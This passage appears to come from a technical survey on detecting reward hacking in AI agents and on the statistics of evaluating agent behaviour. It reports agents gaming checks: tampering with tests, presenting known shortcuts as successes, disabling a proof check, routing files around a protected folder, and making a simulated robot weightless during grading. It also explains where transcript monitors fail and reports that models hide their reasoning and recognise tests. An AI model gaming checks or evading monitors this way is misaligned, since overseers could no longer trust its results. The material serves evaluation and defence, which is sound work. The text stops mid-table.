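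None of the 132 submitted bypasses earned any reward, so by the comparison that Kirgis and colleagues recommend, the detected cheating didn't inflate the benchmark's scores. The cheating also couldn't be detected from the scores alone, because an agent that tampered with the tests got the same zero as one that worked honestly and failed.

The defences' perfect record is harder to interpret. The reviewing model saw the grader's output, so its judgement wasn't independent of whether the grader had caught something. A bypass that got past the grader and left no visible sign would be recorded as a legitimate success, so Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

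### When an agent names its own shortcut

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by planting the shortcuts themselves. They asked seven agents to build models that predict values from tables of artificial data. In one task, the training data and the visible test data describe the same individuals, so an agent can exploit what it knows about them instead of learning a rule that works for anyone. A second task has near-copies of the same rows in both sets, and in a third the labels are random, so there is nothing to learn. A hidden test set without the shortcut shows whether a good score on the visible test data reflects a rule that works on new data.

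Two language models judged 1,258 runs, using the hidden test results as part of the evidence. Both labelled 681 of them as reward hacking. Another model then read what the agents had written in those 681 runs.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
| Mentioned only overfitting or generalisation | 225 | 33.0% |
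| Showed no awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

The first two rows total 404 runs, or 59.3%. Prasad and colleagues also give a figure of 92.4%, which includes the third row. The lower figure is better to use, because a passing remark about overfitting doesn't show that the agent had noticed the particular shortcut.

Even 59.3% is too high an estimate of how often the agents knowingly cheated. An agent may write that averages for each individual predict the target well, and regard using them as good modelling. In half of all runs, the instructions did not discourage this. The judges' definition of reward hacking also covered ordinary optimisation that happened to produce a solution that fails on new data. The 16.6% of runs in which the agent questioned its own method and submitted the result anyway are much stronger evidence of knowing cheating.

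In the other half of the runs, the instructions explicitly ruled out leakage, duplicates and overlap between individuals. Reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, but the agents' writing changed considerably more. Prasad and colleagues compared matched runs in which the same model hacked the same task under both sets of instructions. The share that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share that questioned its validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. An evaluator who only counted such admissions might conclude that cheating had become more common, even though it had become slightly less common.

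### Dating a drift in style during training

Transcripts saved during training can show when a habit began. For open-ended tasks such as answering health questions, developers often train a model using a second model, the judge, to score each answer against written criteria. If the judge also rewards a certain style, the trained model may learn that style instead of giving better answers. This is hard to study in practice because nobody knows the true quality of the answers or everything the judge rewards.

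Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave the judge a known preference. The reward for each answer was

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,$$

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge, and b is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a tone marked by phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a particular format. The researchers trained a small model with each feature on two kinds of task, instruction following and health questions. The feature took hold in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone in instruction following and format in health questions.

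To date the onset, they tracked the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature. They smoothed both curves and, for each of 12 pairs of thresholds, recorded the first training step at which both curves had reached their thresholds. They used the most common of these 12 steps as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest as the ends of an interval around it.

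Under the reward formula, the average gap is half the share of answers that contain the feature. If 40% of answers contain self-praise, the gap is 0.2. Both curves therefore measure how common the feature is, not whether the clean score has stopped rising. The onset shows when the feature became common, which may not be when the answers got worse.

The eventual damage varied with the planted preference. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted preference. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score to 36.1. With the bonus for tone, the model scored 43.2, losing most of the benefit of training but ending no worse than it started.

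The next table compares the reference onsets with estimates from two detectors, an agent and a monitor. Neither had access to the clean score or the planted feature. The agent had the questions, the answers, the marking criteria and the total score at each step. The monitor did not have the total score, but a second version that had it missed the same three runs.

| Task and feature | Reference onset (interval) | Agent that compares steps | Monitor that reads each step alone |
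|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, wording | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |
| Health, wording | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |

The better detector is a language-model agent that compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, counts that feature over time and narrows down when the change began. Its errors total 120 steps over the six runs. The format run contributes 82 of these, but the estimate lies inside that run's reference interval, which is 142 steps wide. The other detector judged the answers at each step in isolation and missed all three health runs. This is understandable, because one answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when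 nearly all answers end that way.

All six runs contained a drift, so this comparison doesn't show how often the detectors raise false alarms. Each run also had only one planted preference, whereas a real judge may have several that grow together.

Wang and colleagues also looked at why some features spread sooner than others. Early in the instruction-following runs, self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, and it didn't rise sharply until step 478. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers and rose sharply at step 116. Plausibly, training reinforces whatever good answers happen to contain. The pattern also held in the health runs, though six runs is a small sample.

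### From a written plan to a testable model

The drift detector counts what a reader might otherwise notice only as an impression ("the answers have started to praise themselves"). *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) goes further, using what agents wrote to build a model that predicts their prices. The agents are language models competing in a simulated market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. They write down their plans, unlike the Q-learning agents, whose tables of numbers could be interpreted in several ways.

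The study concentrates on two designs. A *point-price agent* posts one price every period after reading the full recent history, including the rival's prices. A *distribution agent* reads a summary of its own results every 25 periods and assigns a probability to each price on a grid. Prices stayed high when both sellers were point-price agents and fell close to cost when both were distribution agents.

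About 94% of the point-price agents' written plans discussed the opponent, for example how to avoid a price war, compared with 34% of the distribution agents' plans. The distribution agents' plans more often discussed which price ranges had been profitable (98%, compared with 21% for the point-price agents). A possible explanation is that the point-price agents anticipate the rival's reaction, while the distribution agents search for profitable prices.

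Bichler and colleagues treat the plans only as clues, because a model's explanation of its choice can be incomplete or wrong. The plans may also partly reflect what was in the prompt, since an agent that never sees its rival's prices has little to write about them. In their experiments, when agents saw full histories and the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of plans discussed the opponent, whether the agent posted one price or a distribution. When agents saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden, only 3% to 6% of plans did.

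To test the explanation for the distribution agents, the researchers wrote a simple model that uses no language at all. It gives each price level k on the grid a score:

$$S_k=v_k-\beta_{\text{fail}}\,\phi_k-\beta_{\text{loc}}\max(k-m,\,0).$$

Here v is the recent profit at that price, φ measures recent failures there, and m is the price the agent has used most often recently. The last term penalises only prices above m. The model gives higher-scoring prices a higher probability, occasionally tries slightly higher prices, and keeps part of the agent's previous price distribution as inertia.

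For example, suppose m is 8, the last penalty is 0.1 per level, and neither price level 8 nor price level 10 has failed. If their recent profits are 0.35 and 0.40, their scores are 0.35 and 0.20. The model favours level 8 although level 10 earned more. Levels below 8 carry no such penalty, so the model moves down more readily than up.

Bichler and colleagues fitted the model on some runs and tested it on others. Distribution agents usually changed little from one update to the next, so a rule that predicts no change was the most accurate overall. But on the 22% of updates where the average price moved by at least one level, the model's search component did better than that rule in all seven market settings. The researchers also had the full model play in the agent's place against the same opponents. Its final price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074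 for the alternatives.

The test also corrected the first reading of the plans. The agents often wrote about prices that had failed, yet the fitted penalty for failure was close to zero, though failures may still matter through low profits, which the first term already includes. The downward drift came from the reluctance to try higher prices. An early version of the model had no inertia and undercut learning opponents in 81% of late periods, compared with 59% for the agent. The researchers added inertia after noticing this, which makes the test slightly less independent, although they estimated the strength of the inertia without using the test runs.

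The explanation for the point-price agents has had no comparable test, and the model isn't meant to cover these agents. One run does suggest that they can predict an opponent's prices. The opponent followed a fixed rule, raising its price by one level after a sale and lowering it after a period without a sale. From the third period on, the agent posted the same price as the opponent in every period, and both reached the maximum in period 21. Copying the opponent's last price would have left the agent one level behind, so it must have anticipated each rise in some way.

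That still doesn't confirm what the agent's plans suggest, that it avoids undercutting its rival because it fears a price war. An evaluator could test this by telling the agent that the current period is the last one. An agent that had held back only for that reason should then undercut its rival, because it would have no future prices to protect.

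## How reliable automated transcript readers are

The language models that read transcripts in these audits can miss hacks or flag runs that contain none. How much each error matters depends on how common hacks are.

### From scores to flags

A typical detector is a language model that reads a transcript and rates from 0 to 100 how likely the run is to contain reward hacking. The evaluator chooses a *threshold*, often 50, and flags every run that reaches it. *Recall* is the share of hacks that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of honest runs that it flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises both. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, since it measures how often a hack scores higher than an honest run. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many hacks or flag many honest runs at the chosen threshold.

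Suppose 2% of 10,000 runs are hacks, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%. It flags 160 of the 200 hacks and 343 of the other 9,800 runs, so only 32% of its flags are correct. The table shows results for the same detector when hacks make up other shares of the runs.

| Share of hacks | Hacks in 10,000 runs | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
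|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80 | 64 | 347 | 16% |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 343 | 32% |
| 4.1% | 410 | 328 | 336 | 49% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 175 | 96% |

The last row resembles many datasets for testing detectors, in which about half the runs are hacks. The rates of 0.8% and 4.1% are for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, respectively, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Several other models had rates above 10%.

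Accuracy is a poor guide when hacks are rare. If 2% of runs contain hacks, the detector labels 96.2% of runs correctly, but a detector that never flags anything would be right 98% of the time. Raising the detector's threshold can help a lot. If this lowered recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%, there would be 120 true flags and 49 false ones in 10,000 runs.

Raw flags also exaggerate how common hacking is. The 503 flags in the example suggest a rate of 5%, two and a half times the true one. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this:

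$$\text{share of hacks}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}}=\frac{0.0503-0.035}{0.80-0.035}=0.02.$$

The correction is fragile, though. An evaluator who believed the false-positive rate to be 4.5% would get 0.7% from the same flags.

If people check every flag and discard the false ones, the count is too low because it leaves out the cases the automated reader missed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how many cases the monitor missed by using cases that staff had found by hand. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

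### A high average and a weak spot

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, converted eleven public datasets on reward hacking, 92,761 rows in all, to one format. They tested six language models as detectors, without extra training, on the six datasets available when they started. These six contain 5,021 usable transcripts, about half of them hacks.

Two of the six datasets, MALT and TRACE, show agents using tools over many steps. The table compares results on these two with results on the other four. It omits the sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before the researchers could test it on MALT.

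| Detector | AUROC, all pooled | AUROC, average of datasets | False-positive rate | Accuracy, tool use | Accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

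For the first four models, accuracy is 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on tool use. The published differences imply that Qwen 3.5 Flash caught about 70% of the hacks in tool-use runs and wrongly flagged 9–10% of the clean runs. On the other datasets, it caught about 94% and wrongly flagged about 2%. If 2% of 10,000 tool-use runs were hacks, it would produce about 140 true flags and more than 900 false ones, a far worse ratio than its overall rates would give.

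Pooling datasets can inflate a detector's AUROC if, for example, the detector merely recognises which dataset a transcript came from. Suppose dataset A has 90 hacks and 10 clean runs, while dataset B has 10 hacks and 90 clean runs. A detector that gives every run in A a score of 80 and every run in B a score of 20 has an AUROC of 0.5 within each dataset, the same as guessing. Pooling the datasets raises its AUROC to 0.90 (counting ties as half), because most hacks come from A and most clean runs from B.

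That isn't a large problem in RH-Detect, because about half of each dataset is hacks. The per-dataset averages are at most 0.02 below the pooled figures, and GPT-5 Nano's average is higher than its pooled figure. The mix of transcripts matters more, because 73% come from two datasets of simpler tasks in which researchers had prompted a model to hack, and only 19% involve tool use. Quan and colleagues also excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (word fragments), which removed 153 of the 572 MALT runs. Agents in real use can easily produce transcripts that long.

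Tool use may not cause the gap, because MALT and TRACE also differ from the other datasets in length, kinds of hack and who labelled them. GPT-5 Nano does better on these two datasets and is the most accurate of the five models at this threshold, although an evaluator choosing a detector by pooled AUROC would have ranked it last. It tends to give high scores to everything, which lowers its accuracy on easy clean runs but may catch hacks that the other models score below 50.

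### With and without the agent's reasoning

Quan and colleagues also tested what happens when a detector doesn't see the agent's written reasoning, or sees nothing else. The figures are AUROC.

| Detector | Full transcript | Reasoning removed | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (a small model) | 0.779 | 0.849 | 0.655 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.588 |

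The small model does better without the reasoning, perhaps because plausible justifications mislead it or because the text is shorter. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, removing the reasoning raises the share of pairs in the wrong order from 2.3% to 5.0%. All three models do poorly when given only the reasoning, although that may partly be because some transcripts contain no separate reasoning. The last two rows cover only 800 transcripts and exclude MALT, so they don't show how much the reasoning helps with MALT's long runs.

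Training a detector on known hacks also has mixed results. After training, the small model had an AUROC of 0.997 on new transcripts from datasets it had trained on. When Quan and colleagues held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the average AUROC was 0.895, up from 0.859 before training. On the *School of Reward Hacks* dataset, however, training lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729. A detector's score on familiar data therefore poorly predicts its score on a new benchmark.

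### Comparing runs side by side

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, the harder of the two tool-use datasets for the small model. It has 517 transcripts of coding work, 268 with a hack and 249 without, averaging 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them under instructions to make the hacks subtle and the clean runs hard to recognise as clean. Three software engineers reviewed the results and rejected about a fifth. The transcripts are realistic but invented, and the false-positive rate on them may be higher than on ordinary work.

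Deshpande and colleagues asked language models to judge the transcripts singly or in groups of five or ten. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. They call this score the Detection Rate, but define it as a *macro F1* score rather than the share of hacks caught. It averages two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for clean runs, each combining recall with precision (the share of the judge's labels for that class that are correct). With TRACE's mix of hacks and clean runs, a judge that flagged nothing would score 33%. A judge with no false flags would score 45% if it caught 12% of the hacks, and 63% if it caught 35%.

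Excessive caution seems to be part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it read transcripts one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it read them in groups of ten, presumably because it could see from the other runs what normal work looks like. Comparison also helped the agent that identified when style drifted during training.

The judges did better when more of the group was clean. The highest share tested was 90% clean runs, which means one hack in a group of ten. If only 2% of runs are hacks, about 82% of groups of ten contain none. A judge that flagged the oddest run in each of those groups would produce about 820 false flags in 10,000 runs. Evaluators should test judges on groups with no hacks before relying on the improvement.

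Judges often failed to flag a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted it, or because the agent had been open about it. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering, though people may disagree about which is which too.

Asking a second model to confirm each flag would remove some false flags, but fewer than if the two models' errors were independent. With independent and equally frequent errors, the second model would cut the 343 false flags in the first example to 12 and keep 128 of the true ones. But the three best judges on TRACE agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, and all three flagged the same 3.5% of clean runs, so their errors overlap.

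### What the host system knows

A judge may also fail because the transcript lacks the deciding fact. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 456 runs drawn from more than 31,000 public ones. Three annotators reviewed each run, and 314 runs received a final label of reward hacking. In one test, a language model was given the task, the transcript and the result, and classified runs as hacks or honest with 36.4% accuracy. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

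Zheng and colleagues describe the sample as 40 hacking and non-hacking runs, which could mean 40 in total or 40 of each kind. The error rates fit 40 of each kind, with 26 hacks missed and 25 honest runs flagged. No split of 40 runs in total would give both percentages.

They conclude that a transcript alone doesn't contain enough information, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. A judge guessing at random would get about 50% of such a sample right, and would score as low as this judge's 36% only about one time in a hundred. Reversing every answer would have given 64%, so the judge may have been using a different definition of reward hacking from the annotators'.

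Zheng and colleagues count a forbidden attempt as a hack even if it fails. In one run, the agent couldn't write to a protected output folder, so it sent its file through an unguarded service that manages the container (the sealed environment where the agent works). The grader rejected the file and gave no reward. The annotators still labelled the run a hack, but a judge looking for undeserved reward could reasonably call it clean.

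A transcript shows what the agent tried, but it often doesn't show which files the agent could read or change, whether the system carried out an action, what the grader received or where the reported score came from. In a theorem-proving task, for example, an agent edited a stored build file and switched off a proof check, but only the second change was in the submission that was graded. The transcript contains both changes, and a record from the host system, which runs the agent and the grader, shows which one the grader used.

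BenchShield collects such records and reached the right verdict in 96% of the runs it judged. It was tested on a different set of 144 runs and gave no verdict on 18 of them. Counting those 18 as failures reduces its accuracy to 84%. It caught 50 of 60 deliberate exploits and wrongly flagged 3 of 84 honest runs (3.6%), so if only 2% of runs were hacks, most of its flags would also be false. The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, whereas scoring all of RH-Detect's transcripts with one detector costs less than $5.

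Host records aren't enough by themselves either. One agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk. Its program also reduced the robot's weight to almost nothing during grading, so that nearly any movement would pass. The agent had changed only files it was allowed to change, and the host records showed no forbidden action. BenchShield caught the hack because a language model read the program and its history of edits, which came from the transcript.

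The difference between 36% and 96% doesn't measure the value of host records alone, because the samples differ and BenchShield also uses language models. A cleaner test would give one judge the same runs with and without the records. The 36% also isn't directly comparable with RH-Detect's results.

| | RH-Detect | BenchShield's transcript test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 5,021 | Apparently 80 |
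| Origin | Mostly hacks that researchers prompted | Public benchmark runs |
| Labels | Taken from six datasets | Annotators who also saw grading records |
| Failed attempts | Depends on the dataset | Count as hacks |
| Accuracy | 93% for the best detector | 36% |

The closest comparison is with RH-Detect's tool-use transcripts, where accuracy was 76% to 83%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the labels, because BenchShield's annotators could use evidence that the judge did not have. Some of the judge's errors may therefore have been unavoidable.

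### Less visible reasoning and more suspicion of tests

Results from today's transcripts may not hold for later models. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

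Models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

This needn't ruin detectors that rely mainly on actions, since Qwen 3.5 Flash still had an AUROC of 0.950 without the reasoning. It would do more damage to studies of whether an agent knew it was cheating. Prasad and colleagues, for example, found agents that questioned their own shortcut and submitted it anyway, and the evidence came entirely from what the agents had written.

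AISI also found that models often suspect they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test, according to 凤凰网科技. Even if a detector labelled every transcript from such a test correctly, the resulting rate of hacking could differ from the rate in ordinary use.

A test can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. The study compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

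A wrong guess about the test's purpose may explain part of this. The models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warnings as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that they tested only six models.

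Evaluators can avoid the artificial setting by reading logs of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. But hacks are probably rarer in these logs than in tests built to provoke them, so a larger share of the detector's flags would be false.

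## Sampling error, thresholds and strategies that look alike

Sampling error, like automated readers, can cause false alarms. The L1 distance between two samples from the same pricing policy is almost always above zero, because the share of each price varies by chance. An evaluator needs to know how large this chance distance is before treating a measured distance as a difference in behaviour.

### How much distance chance produces

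Suppose a policy posts a certain price with probability p, and the evaluator records n independent steps. The share of steps at that price varies between samples with variance p(1 − p)/n, and the difference between two samples has twice that variance. In large samples the difference is roughly normal. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding up over all the prices gives

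$$\mathbb{E}[L_1]\approx\sum_k\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{2p_k(1-p_k)}{n}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi n}}\sum_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

The table applies this to the rival hotel's price shares, as Zhu and Chang report them.

| Price | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 | 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share p | 4.88% | 42.58% | 22.51% | 15.17% | 11.35% | 3.50% | 0.01% |
| √(p(1 − p)) | 0.215 | 0.494 | 0.418 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 0.184 | 0.010 |

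The last row adds to about 2.00, so the expected distance is about 2.25/√n. Two samples of 3,000 steps (100 seasons) from this policy would differ by about 0.04, and two samples of 300,000 steps by about 0.004. If the hotel used all seven prices equally often, the distance would be slightly larger. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) gives √(2(k − 1)/(πn)) as the approximate worst-case error when estimating k shares from one sample. For two samples of 3,000 steps, this is about 0.05.

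Individual comparisons vary around these averages. By the same approximation, two samples of 3,000 steps from the rival's policy would differ by more than 0.05 about a quarter of the time, so an evaluator with a tolerance of 0.05 would reject a perfect copy that often.

The true floor is usually higher, because steps within a season are correlated. A strong market can keep prices high for weeks, so 30 days from one season tell the evaluator less than one day from each of 30 seasons. If the correlation between any two days of a season is 0.1, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, and the floor for 100 seasons roughly doubles to 0.08. If the hotel kept one price for the whole of each season, the 3,000 steps would be worth only 100, and the floor would be 0.23. (A hotel that follows the same price calendar every season is an exception, since its shares hardly vary.)

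An evaluator can avoid these assumptions by measuring the floor: split the reference policy's seasons at random into two halves, calculate the L1 distance between the halves, and repeat this many times. Keeping seasons whole means the result includes the correlation within them. Because each half contains only half the seasons, the measured floor is √2 times as high as it would be for the full set.

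In the first hotel paper, the repaired agent's distance from the rival was 0.0196, based on five training runs with 10,000 test seasons each. Even if each season counted as a single step, the floor for 50,000 seasons would be about 0.010. So the agent's prices probably differ from the rival's, but changing the price on 1% of days would remove the difference. With enough data, almost any two policies turn out to differ, so the evaluator also has to decide how large a difference matters.

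### When a wide interval counts as a pass

Zhu and Chang check whether the rival's average RevPAR, occupancy and room rate fall inside the learner's 95% confidence intervals, calculated across training runs. The repaired agent earned 108.178 against the rival's 108.066 and passed on all three measures. Zhu and Chang also check whether the repaired agent's averages fall inside the student's intervals.

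The problem is that inconsistent learners pass the check more easily because their intervals are wider. The table compares two invented learners with a rival that always earns 108.

| | Erratic learner | Consistent learner |
|---|---|---|
| RevPAR in five training runs | 90, 95, 105, 115, 120 | 107.5, 107.6, 107.6, 107.6, 107.7 |
| 95% interval for the average | 89.2 to 120.8 | 107.5 to 107.7 |
| Rival's 108 inside the interval? | Yes | No |
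| 90% interval for the gap from 108 | −15.2 to +9.2 | −0.47 to −0.33 |
| Equivalent within a margin of 1? | No | Yes |

The erratic learner passes the interval check even though all its runs were at least 3 away from the rival, while the consistent learner fails even though all its runs were within 0.5 of the rival.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that failing to detect a difference can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. An *equivalence test* separates these cases by starting from the opposite assumption, that the policies differ by at least some margin δ. The evaluator then tests whether the data rule out a gap of −δ or lower and a gap of +δ or higher. With an estimated gap Δ̂ and standard error SE, the policies pass if

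$$-\delta<\hat\Delta-t\,\mathrm{SE}\quad\text{and}\quad\hat\Delta+t\,\mathrm{SE}<\delta,$$

where t is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains why running two tests needs no correction here: the gap can't be both too low and too high, so at most one of the two assumptions can be true.

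The consistent learner in the table is detectably different from the rival and also equivalent to it within 1. Both results can hold because the difference is real but too small to matter to the owner.

The margin has to come from outside the data. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking how large a difference would change a decision, and they cite a drug regulation standard that requires the 90% interval for the ratio between two drugs to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) likewise recommends fixing the bounds in advance.

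Whether the student passes depends on the margin. It averaged 107.960, with a 95% interval starting at 107.026, against a target of 108.060. If the target is exact and the interval is symmetric, the 90% interval for the gap runs from roughly −0.85 to +0.65, so the student passes with a margin of 1 but fails with a margin of 0.5.

An evaluator who has not set a margin in advance can still report which differences the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such results as exclusion bounds rather than declarations of equivalence. One of its replications could exclude only effects above 0.427 standard deviations, so the paper advises treating that replication as inconclusive.

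For an L1 distance, only the upper confidence limit matters, because the distance can't be negative. The evaluator should require that limit, not just the estimate, to be below the tolerance. A small sample would then make the test harder to pass.

### More test seasons or more training runs

More test seasons will help an owner who has already chosen an agent and needs to know how that one frozen policy behaves. A researcher who claims that a training *method* produces disciplined agents needs more training runs. Confidence intervals across runs apply to the method, and a particular agent could be far from the average.

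Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of error. If σ² is the variance between training runs, v the average variance from testing each run on a limited sample, and n the number of runs, then the average score has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2+v}{n},$$

provided each run has its own test sample. More test data reduces only v. Suppose a hotel agent's RevPAR has a standard deviation of 1 between training runs and 10 between seasons. With five runs of 10,000 seasons each, the standard error is 0.449. Testing each run on a million seasons would reduce it only to 0.447, whereas using 20 runs of 10,000 seasons would halve it.

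Knopov and Shvai began with a comparison of two ways of training image models. The average AUROC scores were within 0.006 of each other, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed with two runs per method. They calculate that the test had only about a 3% chance of passing. An 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

### What averages over training runs hide

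Training runs can also differ in kind, so that their average describes none of them. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model and a small neural network to play a simplified form of Leduc poker. In this game, each player has one hidden card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. Each system had three training runs of 200 games, and each trained player then played 60 test games.

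| Training run | Network: chips won per game | Language model: chips won per game | Language model: raises out of opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 68 of 68 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.18 | 0 of 89 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 68 of 68 |
| All | 0.78 | 0.69 | 136 of 225 |

Two of the three trained language model players always raised and the third never did. Their overall rate, raising at 60% of opportunities, looks like that of a player that mixes its actions. The language model's average winnings also make it look slightly worse than the network, although it did better in two of the three runs.

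The second run's loss may be partly due to the cards rather than to its not raising, because the test games differed from row to row and the network also had its worst result in that row. Luan and colleagues treat the three training runs, not the 360 games, as the units of evidence, and conclude that the experiment shows neither an improvement nor equivalence.

They found a similar problem in Connect Four when comparing language-model players trained with and without an extra reward for individual moves. Over seven training runs, the extra reward changed the win rate by an average of −0.24 percentage points, but the effect in single runs ranged from −17.22 to +16.67. In an earlier batch, the players with the extra reward won ten fewer of their 180 games. All ten games that made the difference repeated the same pair of move sequences, so they provided about as much evidence as one observation.

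With many more runs, an evaluator can count how often each pattern occurs. In *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion*, Siegieda (2026) ran 1,000 simulations of two Q-learning firms that take turns changing their prices. The firms have zero costs and choose from seven prices between 0 and 1, and the firm with the lower price gets all the customers. Siegieda grouped the runs by their average lower price and average higher price.

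| Final behaviour | Share of runs | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 0.110 |
| Both charge 1/2, the monopoly price | 25.2% | 0.125 |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 0.111 |
| Prices rise and fall in cycles | 29.5% | 0.094 |

The average profit over all runs is 0.109, almost the same as when both firms charge 1/3, but most runs did not end that way. The average price is about 0.42, which isn't a price the firms could choose. Profit also doesn't distinguish the runs at 1/3 from those at 2/3. Each firm earns p(1 − p)/2 when both charge p, so profit is the same at both prices, although customers pay twice as much at 2/3.

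Experiments with few runs can miss some of these outcomes. Three runs would include no cycle about 35% of the time, and ten runs would miss the price of 2/3 about 71% of the time.

The shares also help to check broader conclusions, such as Siegieda's argument that giving the firms memories of different lengths shifts prices upwards. This holds when one firm remembers an extra period, as the share of runs at the monopoly price rises from 25.2% to 51.2%. But when one firm has no memory, 74.2% of runs settle at 1/6 and the average price falls to about 0.23. Prices are also steadier in that case because the cycles disappear.

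Siegieda chose the number of groups partly because the result was easy to interpret, and the cycling group may contain several different cycles. The price grid is also coarse, and earlier work found more cycling on finer grids.

The same question applies to the hotel results. Zhu and Chang give a single set of price shares for the ten training runs of plain PPO, with each price charged on between 4% and 30% of days. Those shares could come from ten agents that each vary their prices widely, which would suggest random pricing, or from ten agents that each stick to a few prices, which would suggest that training settles on different habits in different runs.

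### The cost of adding slices

Testing each situation separately can reveal failures that occur only in some of them, such as the student's weakness early in the season when few rooms are left. But each test then covers fewer days, and each extra test is another chance for a false alarm.

The table shows the effect of dividing 1,000 seasons, or 30,000 days, into equal slices. It assumes that days are independent and that the rival's prices occur in the same shares in every slice as they do overall. The "false alarm" column assumes that each slice has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The last column assumes that an acceptable policy has an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test in each slice.

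| Slices | Days in each | Chance L1 distance in each | At least one false alarm | Acceptable policy passes every slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.013 | 5% | 80% |
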